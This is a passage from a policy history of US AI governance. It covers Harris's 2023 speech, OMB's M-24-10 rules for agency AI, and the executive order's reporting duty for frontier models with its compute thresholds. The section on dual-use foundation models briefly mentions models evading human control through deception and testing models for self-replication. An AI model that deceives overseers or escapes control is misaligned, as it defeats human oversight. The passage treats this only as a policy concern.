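Two days after the signing, Harris spoke at the US embassy in London, on the eve of her appearance at a British summit on AI safety. Her speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. She said that people called these threats existential, and that they were profound and demanded global action. Then she described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit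 photographs, and about the family of a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

Harris proposed that AI safety should mean "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole down to threats to individuals. The proposal was deliberate, as a White House note to reporters shows. The note, kept by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists defining AI safety as one of the speech's three goals and places bias and misinformation among harms "already happening". The news agencies repeated the phrase, as in Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023).

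The "false choice" Harris rejected in London was between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She also declined to choose between present harms and catastrophe, defining "safety" broadly enough to cover both. This definition answered Mitchell's charge that people who talked about catastrophe were ignoring active harms. It did not settle how to divide staff and money between present harms and catastrophic risks, and a broad definition can hide that decision.

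The policies Harris listed drew on both framings. She mentioned the reporting program for hospitals, the test results that developers would have to submit, a new AI Safety Institute, and steps toward requirements for the government's own use of AI. She also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. She was blunter about the companies' promises than the July announcement had been, saying they were a minimum because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and communities.

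### A swing or an addition

The documents show that rights-based policy expanded in 2023 rather than giving way to frontier risk. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House's main rights-based product was the Blueprint, a white paper without legal force, and OMB's guidance on agency AI was overdue. Congress had required that guidance in a 2020 law, and Friedler and Selbst note that Congress essentially repeated the instruction in 2022 because OMB still had not complied. Biden did not withdraw any rights measures in 2023 to make room for new ones. By the end of October, he had put the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination into the equity order, set OMB a deadline, and assigned the labor, housing, health and agriculture departments work on automated decisions.

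Frontier-risk policy gained more because it started with so little. The Blueprint had barely touched it. A year later, 15 companies had made public promises, several agencies had orders to study or test dangerous capabilities, and the largest developers had a duty to report. The 2023 policies added frontier risk to rights protection rather than replacing it, but people who feared that rights would be crowded out had some grounds for complaint. The government imposed a new reporting duty for frontier risk, while it addressed discrimination by private employers and lenders through guidance and encouragement. Employers and lenders had no such duty before 2023 either, so rights advocates missed out on a new protection but kept what they already had.

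Officials' attention is harder to measure than their policies. The White House met with advocates focused on rights protection and with those focused on frontier risk, and the delay in OMB's guidance began well before ChatGPT's release. Still, nobody can know whether officials would have gone further on hiring or lending if the extinction statement had not been published that year.

Putting both framings into one order made them easier to revoke together, although Congress had separately required the OMB guidance but not the reports on powerful models.

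## The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

OMB published draft rules for the government's own use of AI two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Friedler and Selbst point out that its staff must have started work on them earlier. The public submitted 208 written comments over the next month. OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the 150-day deadline Biden had set. OMB answered the comments in a companion document, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which explains many of the choices in the rules.

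M-24-10 required agencies to list their uses of AI, identify those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and apply the minimum practices to them. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to bring each such use into compliance, have an extension or waiver for it, or stop it. The draft had set an August 1 deadline, which commenters called too aggressive. OMB gave agencies four more months, which moved the deadline past the presidential election.

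Each agency also had 60 days to name a chief AI officer to run the process. The job could go to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI.

### Systems outside the rules

OMB took its definition of AI from a defense law and added that no system is too simple to count. But the definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This exception, which the Blueprint did not have, left at least one consequential system outside OMB's rules.

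Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses the Risk Classification Assessment after it arrests people for immigration violations. The tool weighs a person's community ties, criminal history and special vulnerabilities, and makes a recommendation for certain detention decisions. An officer then decides, and a supervisor reviews the decision. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, explained in *AI at DHS* (2024) that the department left the tool off its list of AI uses because it does not meet M-24-10's definition of AI. It automates rules that ICE staff used to apply on paper forms, and it does not learn from data. Hysen read the text correctly, but a person in detention has the same interest in an accurate recommendation whether officials or an algorithm chose the rules. Commenters had asked OMB to include automated decision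 systems by name, and OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI.

The largest exclusions are for national security. M-24-10 does not apply to AI that is part of a "national security system", a category in federal law that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices to their other systems either, though OMB encouraged them to. The Defense Department must apply the practices outside national security systems, but it can report totals instead of publishing a list of individual uses.

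Several commenters feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to exempt a system it used for policing or immigration. Others asked what would happen to systems with both security and civilian functions, or systems that intelligence agencies share with civilian ones. OMB replied that Biden's order had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, which he issued in October 2024, and that the law limits when an agency can label a system this way. The first point explains well why OMB could not cover these systems itself. The second is weaker, because the commenters were objecting that the legal category is too broad. OMB gave no specific answer about shared systems.

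M-24-10 also doesn't cover decisions by states, such as the one in the Medicaid case. Commenters wanted the practices to apply to federally funded state and local programs. OMB said that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope, and M-24-10 only encourages agencies to consider the practices when they choose criteria for grants.

### Which uses count

M-24-10 requires safeguards for two categories of AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that concerns a specific person or organization and has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if it produces an action, or supplies a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical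 infrastructure or strategic assets. One use can fall into both categories.

OMB did not define "principal basis". It wrote "a" rather than "the", so a decision can presumably have more than one, and a system can be covered even if a human has the final say. Systems that play only a minor part in a decision are not covered. The Blueprint's "meaningfully impact" test was easier to meet.

OMB added two lists of 14 purposes each that it presumes to qualify, so that agencies would not have to argue every case from scratch. Medical diagnosis is on both. The rights list also includes gunshot detection, face matching by police, tenant screening and detecting fraud in government services. The lists apply when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which again is looser than "principal basis". An agency can take a use off the list only if its chief AI officer personally decides,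 after a written risk assessment of that system in its setting, that the use does not meet the definition. The officer must report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

Hysen took 27 DHS uses off the list. One was the AI in surveillance towers along the border, which distinguishes people from things of similar shape. Border agents look at every alert before they act, so he concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision about someone's rights. He would have decided differently if the AI had predicted whether the person belonged to a smuggling group, or had sent agents out without human review. He still told the agency to meet the minimum practices for the towers by February 2025, because of public interest in them.

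By contrast, Hysen classified ICE's Hurricane Score as rights-impacting. The score predicts whether someone released from detention under electronic monitoring will break the terms of release. It does not recommend detention, and officers are supposed to treat it as one input among many. Hysen's reason for the classification was that the score was one of many factors in officers' decisions. The result is sensible, but it stretches the words "principal basis", and a less cautious official could have used the same facts to leave the score out.

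New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticized the department for defining impact too narrowly. DHS first classified 33 percent of its AI uses as rights- or safety-impacting, but the share fell to 20 percent after it downgraded several immigration tools. New America also cited the Brennan Center for Justice, which objected that OMB's approach focuses on effects on individuals and plays down the wider system. Surveillance towers, for example, can change how closely the government watches a whole stretch of border even if no single alert decides anyone's case.

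### The minimum practices

Nine practices apply to both categories, and six more apply only to rights-impacting AI.

| Practice | What the agency has to do | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the AI's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data | Both |
| Real-world testing | Test under conditions close to those of actual use | Both |
| Independent evaluation | Get a review from officials who did not help develop the system | Both |
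| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for declining performance and new effects on people | Both |
| Regular risk review | Repeat the human review and the testing at least once a year | Both |
| Mitigation | Reduce new risks, or stop if they remain unacceptable | Both |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and not to trust it blindly | Both |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that the AI may not make without extra human involvement | Both |
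| Public notice | Describe the system in plain language and tell people who deal with it | Both |
| Discrimination testing | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful gaps | Rights only |
| Consultation | Ask affected communities and use their feedback | Rights only |
| Discrimination monitoring | Keep checking for discrimination after launch | Rights only |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Tell people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them | Rights only |
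| Human review and remedy | Give people a way to contest the result before a human | Rights only |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative to the AI | Rights only |

Under several of these practices, an agency should not use an AI system if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, or if tests fail to show that the system will deliver those benefits. The agency must also stop using AI in its decisions if it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination against a protected group.

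When Hysen's office reviewed the Hurricane Score, it found that ICE had been using it without adequate tests for bias. M-24-10 gave the department a reason to run those tests before the deadline. Hysen's staff and ICE compared the scores with records of who had actually absconded, and checked whether accuracy varied meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that it did not, but he gave no error rates, so readers could not check his conclusion. Similar accuracy can also hide different kinds of error. A score could be equally accurate for people from two countries but wrongly flag people from one more often and wrongly clear people from the other more often.

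The notice rule applies when, for example, an agency denies someone a benefit or treats a transaction as fraudulent. The notice must explain how to contact the agency and describe any right to appeal. To explain a machine learning system's output, an agency can describe the data behind the decision and the general design of the system. OMB did not expect a perfect account of how the system reached its output, since that may be technically impossible. An agency may delay notice during an active criminal investigation.

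Human review and opt-outs apply only "where practicable". OMB also let agencies refuse an opt-out if they use the AI solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct a criminal investigation. This makes sense for suspects, who would otherwise opt out. But an honest claimant flagged by a fraud detector may also have no right to opt out, and has to rely on notice and appeal.

### Extensions, waivers and stopping

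An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year. It had to apply by October 15, 2024, explain why it could not meet the deadline, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and set out a plan for complying.

An agency's own chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, but must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Commenters worried that this gave one official too much discretion, and some wanted OMB to set time limits on waivers or abolish them. OMB kept waivers, but required the officer to certify each year that every waiver was still valid and to publish a summary of the reasons.

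An agency with neither was supposed to stop using the AI, and commenters suggested that OMB enforce this through agencies' budgets. OMB's responses left a great deal to the agencies. It declined to commit to that penalty in advance, saying it had several ways to oversee agencies. It also rejected requests to ban predictive policing, emotion recognition and other specific uses, saying agencies would have to weigh benefits against risks in each case.

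### What OMB took from the Blueprint

Biden's order pointed OMB to both the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Friedler and Selbst argue that the Blueprint had more influence because it names the harms to prevent, whereas an organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework and change very little.

Friedler and her coauthors compare passages from the Blueprint and M-24-10 side by side. She worked on both documents, so she had an interest in finding a connection, but anyone can check the wording.

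| Subject | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights covered | "discrimination, excessive punishment, unlawful surveillance" | "discrimination, excessive punishment, and unlawful surveillance" |
| Purpose of testing | "will work in its real-world context" | "will work in its intended real-world context" |
| Testing standards | "domain-specific best practices, when available" | "domain-specific best practices, when available" |
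| Testing conditions | "mirror as closely as possible the conditions" | "mirror as closely as possible the conditions" |
| Human review | "timely human consideration and remedy" | "timely human consideration and potential remedy" |
| After a failed test | "the possibility of not deploying the system" | "or else the agency should not use the AI" |

The last row shows the biggest strengthening, from an option to an instruction. The word "potential" weakens the provision in the row above, and OMB added further qualifications to the human review requirement, such as "if appropriate".

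OMB's M-24-10 has no separate set of practices for data privacy, one of the Blueprint's five principles. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify inside the government. They add that one OMB office handles privacy while another led the work on AI.

### Buying AI from companies

An agency can inspect the data and code of a model it builds itself, but it may have to ask the vendor about a model it buys, and M-24-10 gave it little leverage. OMB suggested that agencies ask vendors for voluntary help before the deadline. If a vendor would not share its code or data, the agency could query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency also had to watch for vendors that trained a model on the test data, which would make the model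 look better in testing than in use.

The memorandum's other purchasing advice was sensible but optional. It advised agencies to get documents on a system's limits and training data, test contractors' claims in the setting where the agency would use the AI, and keep vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. OMB also encouraged agencies to require red-teaming results in contracts for generative AI, especially dual-use foundation models, though the risks it listed were mostly discriminatory, misleading or unsafe outputs.

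OMB followed on September 24, 2024, with M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. According to Friedler and Selbst, it sets specific contract requirements and refers back to M-24-10 for the minimum practices. A contract can bind a vendor, unlike a request for voluntary help. Agencies buying AI that affects rights or safety now had to make sure the purchase met the M-24-10 practices and give priority to privacy, security, data ownership and interoperability with other systems.

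M-24-18 came only ten weeks before the deadline for the minimum practices, and a lack of information from vendors was already causing delays. Hysen obtained extensions for five DHS systems so that the department could learn more from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. The systems included a translation app for informal conversations with border officers, a body scanner, and two tools that search social media for information about people already under investigation.

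### What agencies reported

The main public evidence of compliance is the AI use case inventory, the list of AI uses that each covered agency must publish every year. FedScoop noted that earlier inventories were inconsistent. DHS, for instance, had listed ideas it never put into practice and technologies that were not AI.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies for much more detail than before. They had to list planned and retired uses as well as current ones, and to include a use when in doubt. They could withhold information where the law allowed, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. For rights- or safety-impacting AI, they also had to answer questions about the minimum practices, including what the key risks were and how the agency had identified them.

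The inventories were due on December 16, 2024. The first combined list had 1,757 uses, 227 of them rights- or safety-impacting, but it did not yet include the Department of Justice (DOJ). By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting.

| Agency | AI uses | Rights- or safety-impacting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 1% |
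| Justice | 240 | 124 | 52% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 63% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 19% |
| Interior | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 | 12% |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 16% |

Some counts differ. Friedler and Selbst, using a revised version of the file, report 140 impacting uses at DOJ. Hysen counted 39 at DHS.

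Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) both deal with medicine, so the gap between them is striking. Some of it probably reflects differences in their work. The VA runs the country's largest integrated health care network, and a spokesperson told Nextgov (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025) that many of its uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. The VA had also written an internal guide that classified typical uses and gave reasons. But Health and Human Services listed only 4 of its 271 uses as safety- or rights-impacting, which is very low for a health department, and it is unclear from the totals alone whether its uses were mostly harmless or its officials read the definitions narrowly.

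Extensions were far more common than OMB's language about deadlines would suggest. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) reports that 206 of the first 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses had extensions of up to a year, and calls this 91 percent non-compliance. The number may be slightly high, since DHS reported only five extensions, and "non-compliance" is a harsh word for something the rules allowed. Still, the great majority of these uses did not meet all the requirements on time.

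In January 2025 Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, reported that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80 percent of impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent (Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*). Most of the uses granted extra time to comply must therefore already have had an impact assessment. Only about half of rights-impacting uses had a way for people to appeal or opt out, although some of the rest may have qualified for an exception. According to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, agencies most often sought extra time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and the mitigation of new risks.

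### A suicide-risk model and a gunshot detector

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) got extensions for nearly all of its 145 rights- or safety-impacting uses of AI. Friedler and Selbst found that the VA had published careful evaluations of the systems that were already in operation and had no extension. Their example is REACH VET, a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide so that clinicians can review their care.

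The VA was concerned that clinicians might rely too heavily on the model's estimate. It therefore shows them which risk factors led the model to flag a patient and gives only general guidelines on what to do next, so that they have to use their own judgment. The VA also saw a risk that clinicians might spend time on these reviews that would help patients more elsewhere. Finally, it acknowledged that a biased model could direct care unfairly, and it tests for bias across the main demographic groups.

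In other answers, the VA noted that the model was trained on recorded causes of death, and that county coroners may have misclassified some veterans' deaths. It also disclosed that the model's performance was getting worse over time and that an update was under way. It added that all the patients the model identified had complex needs and deserved clinical attention anyway, but the entry that Friedler and Selbst quote gives no figures that would let outsiders judge that reassurance. Still, the VA told the public about a fault in a system it was still using, as OMB's monitoring and disclosure rules intended.

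DOJ took no extensions. For every system in operation that it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". One of these was ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. OMB had included gunshot detection on its list of uses presumed to affect rights or safety, and DOJ classified ShotSpotter accordingly, but then failed to identify any key risks when it assessed the system.

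Friedler and Selbst describe ShotSpotter's false or excessive alerts as well known, citing a study that DOJ itself had funded and a 2021 report by Chicago's inspector general. A false alert can send armed officers to a street where they expect a gunman. In May 2024 the Office of Senator Markey (2024) released a letter asking the DHS inspector general to investigate the department's grants to cities for the system. The letter cited doubts about ShotSpotter's accuracy and concern that it contributed to over-policing of Black, Brown and Latino communities. DOJ also entered "None" for biometric systems, although a 2019 government study had documented differences in face recognition errors by race, age and sex.

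A partial explanation may be that "None" was a placeholder, since DOJ promised on its *AI Inventory* page that more information, including on risk mitigation, would be "forthcoming". The department was also reporting far more uses, with 241 entries on its own list against about 15 the previous year. Its compliance plan described a serious process for finding AI uses that its offices had failed to report, by searching purchasing, privacy and technology records. But M-24-10 required a documented risk assessment before the deadline. If DOJ had done one for ShotSpotter, "None" was a misleading summary of it. If it had not, it should have obtained an extension or a waiver, or stopped using the system.

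The VA asked for more time in nearly every case, and the extensions required it to explain to OMB what was missing and how it would catch up. A count of extensions would put DOJ ahead of the VA but would leave out these explanations.

### The case for leaving judgment to agencies

Friedler and Selbst defend OMB's decision to rely on agencies. They argue that a single technical office in OMB could not examine thousands of systems and would lack the expertise to assess most of them. REACH VET supports this argument, because few people at OMB would have thought of coroners' mistakes or known how a busy clinician might respond to a risk score.

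The drawback is that OMB mostly checks whether an agency has followed a procedure. A form can show OMB that an agency has completed an impact assessment, but OMB needs some knowledge of gunshot detection to tell that the assessment is poor. An agency that wants to keep a system also has the strongest reason to overlook its faults, and under M-24-10 the same agency decides whether the system is AI, whether it matters enough to need safeguards, and what its risks are. However, OMB did not need much expertise to catch the "None" entries, and it should have asked why the entry was the same for every system in operation.

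Canada gives its agencies less discretion. They fill in a questionnaire about a system's purpose, setting, abilities and risks, and the resulting score determines which safeguards apply and who must approve the system. The Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve systems at the highest level. Friedler and Selbst note that an agency can lower its score by offsetting one kind of risk with an unrelated precaution, whereas OMB made every practice mandatory. Agencies also answer the questionnaire themselves, so a careless official could still understate the risks. But the riskiest systems need approval from outside the agency, which M-24-10 did not require.

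Hysen gave public interest as his reason for applying the practices to the border towers and for publishing an account of the Hurricane Score. Friedler and Selbst expect the rules to depend on such outside pressure and on each administration's willingness to enforce them. Biden's term ended five weeks after the inventory deadline. Most of the extensions could have run until December 2025, but by then OMB had replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.

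## The duty to report on the most powerful models

The reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 fell mainly on companies that build AI. It applied to far fewer organizations than M-24-10, which governed agencies that use AI. Section 3(k) of the order defines the models that concerned Biden.

### The definition and its three dangers

Section 3(k) of the White House text defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and generally uses self-supervision, learning by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without human-labeled examples. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

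Most large chatbots meet every condition except possibly the last. Biden gave three examples of what would satisfy it:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

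Weapons and cyberattacks usually involve a person who wants to do harm, but a model could evade control without one, by hiding what it is doing from a developer with good intentions. The list follows the words "such as", so other dangers could also count.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the reporting requirement. This is sensible because anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them if the model is open, can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

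Biden also wanted reports on planned models, which this definition could not identify because nobody can test a model before it exists. He therefore applied the duty to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models and told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions that would determine which ones to report. Until the Secretary did so, the numerical thresholds in the order applied.

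### The thresholds

The main threshold was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The compute threshold for biological models fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained on DNA sequences may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and no use outside biology, and would then fall outside the definition. Yet the interim rule covers "any model" above the threshold. Biden presumably wanted such models reported anyway, but the text is unclear on this.

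A developer can estimate where a planned model will fall with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

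The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁶. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold.

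The compute threshold mattered much more than the minimum number of parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters is arguably large enough for the definition, but it would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, over 50 times as many as Meta used.

Biden also set a threshold for computing clusters. It covered machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real training run might achieve 40 percent of the maximum. At that rate, the cluster would take about 42 minutes to reach the threshold for biological models and about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

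*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, as 312 trillion operations per second. A cluster would need about 320,000 of them to reach the threshold. Few organizations could afford that many, though fewer would be needed with newer chips.

### What companies had to report

Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights.

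They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, along with any steps they had taken to improve those results or make the model more secure. Until NIST, the federal standards institute, finished the testing guidance Biden had ordered, companies had to include any results they had on whether a model could:

- help people outside governments develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discover software flaws and develop ways to exploit them;
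- use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- replicate or spread itself.

The order required companies to report the results of "any" tests they had run, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report. The order is less clear about whether companies would have to run tests once NIST had finished its guidance.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty covered cloud companies that rented out their machines and never trained a model.

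Laboratories did not need the government's approval under section 4.2 to train or release a model. If a laboratory found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it had to report that result, but the section gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to stop the training or block the release. The government could respond only with whatever other powers it had.

Officials sometimes made the duty sound stronger than it was. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar", according to Carrier Management (2024). But section 4.2 set no safety standard for companies to meet. Heim and Koessler also overstate the duty in their introduction, where they write that the order requires companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.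 In their summary, they describe it more accurately as a duty to report on both.

The dispute over the Defense Production Act did not affect the separate plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, because Biden based that plan on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats.

### The first reports and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. The White House then announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, as Fox News reported that weekend.

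By October 2024, companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not say which companies had reported or what they had found. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such information confidential, so outsiders could not judge these reports as they could the "None" entries in the Justice Department's AI inventory.

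A single survey would soon be out of date. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reporting in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the six months after the notice was due. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one, though it could ask for more time to clarify. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

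BIS kept Biden's threshold for models but changed the test for clusters.

| Trigger | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Training compute, mainly biological data | More than 10²³ operations | Same, but in a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, not counting operations a chip can skip |
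| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | One data center | No such limit |

The faster network requirement would exclude some clusters, while dropping the location test would extend the duty to companies that linked machines in several buildings. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the rule of thumb. Otherwise, a company could halve its total by counting them as one.

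BIS added a broad fourth topic to its questions: other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks that "present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS attributed this topic to section 4.2 of the order, but the section does not contain it.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called this a vast underestimate (CCIA, 2024), and it was probably right that quarterly reports on such complex matters would take longer. But several times as much work would still be a small expense for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run.

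CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Twice a year would have been reasonable, since each notice already covered the next six months. But if a cluster can reach the reporting threshold in 29 days, a company reporting once a year could plan, train and release a model between reports.

CCIA's argument about security was stronger. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive but proposed to collect notices by email. CCIA asked for a safer method and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. It also pointed out that the rule didn't make clear what a company should do about a cluster it had already reported and was still running. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised that a simple notice would be enough if nothing had changed, but the proposed legal text didn't include that option for a cluster still in operation.

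Others wanted BIS to collect more information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a voluntary channel for companies' staff and third parties to report to BIS in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. This would have addressed a weakness in the rule, which relied on a developer's own account of its safety tests. An employee who thought a company's report left out a bad result could have told BIS.

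The comment period for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) closed on October 11, 2024, and the bureau had issued no final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A tracker of federal rules still listed the rule as a proposal in February 2026. Without a final rule, companies never had to report under the quarterly system, though they did answer a mandatory survey.

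### Whether any model crossed the line

BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's public estimates are consistent with this. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest figure Epoch gives for any model released before 2025, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or half the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o is at 3.8 × 10²⁵, level with Meta's model.

These estimates are rough. Google and OpenAI did not publish enough detail for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the numbers partly from the models' scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Gemini 1.0 Ultra slightly above the reporting threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, a model that does extra computation while answering.

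*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model that clearly exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10²⁶. xAI released the model in February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would need about 133 days for that much training. Even with a much faster cluster, xAI almost certainly did some of the training while the order was in force. It would have had to report its plans even earlier, but whether it did so is not public.

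The Commerce Department announced that companies had reported red-team results when no released model was known to exceed the threshold, which is a little puzzling. The most likely explanation is that BIS chose which companies to survey based on the models they planned to build, then also asked about their existing models.

The threshold would have covered many more models within a few years. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 estimates ranged from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it surged. By September 2025, several models had probably crossed the threshold, with xAI's Grok 4 the largest, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

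### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could make industry produce what the military needed. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argues that Biden stretched the act too far. Earlier presidents mostly used it to secure physical goods in a crisis, such as minerals for the defense stockpile or ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Biden was asking for information rather than goods.

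The act lets a president require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Mehra accepts that this power is broad, but points out that the reports must help to enforce or administer the act, or support studies of whether American industry can meet the needs of national defense. The dispute is therefore over whether asking an AI laboratory about its tests for biological weapons risks counts as such a study.

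The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the government needed information about dual-use foundation models for national defense. Makers of missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, it wrote, and would need these models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know who was building them and whether to encourage companies to build more. BIS said the government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for equipment that could kill people in an accident, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

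The arguments about supply, reliability and tampering fit the act well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long surveyed defense suppliers, as its head, Alan Estevez, noted in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The argument about adversaries is less conventional, and is the closest to the concern behind frontier-risk policy.

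BIS could have made that argument better. It quoted only the first sentence of the act's definition of national defense, which covers military production, homeland security and similar programs. The next sentence, which Mehra quotes, includes the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress added that language after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly out of concern for power grids and telecommunications. A model that can find flaws in a utility's software is relevant to protecting the grid.

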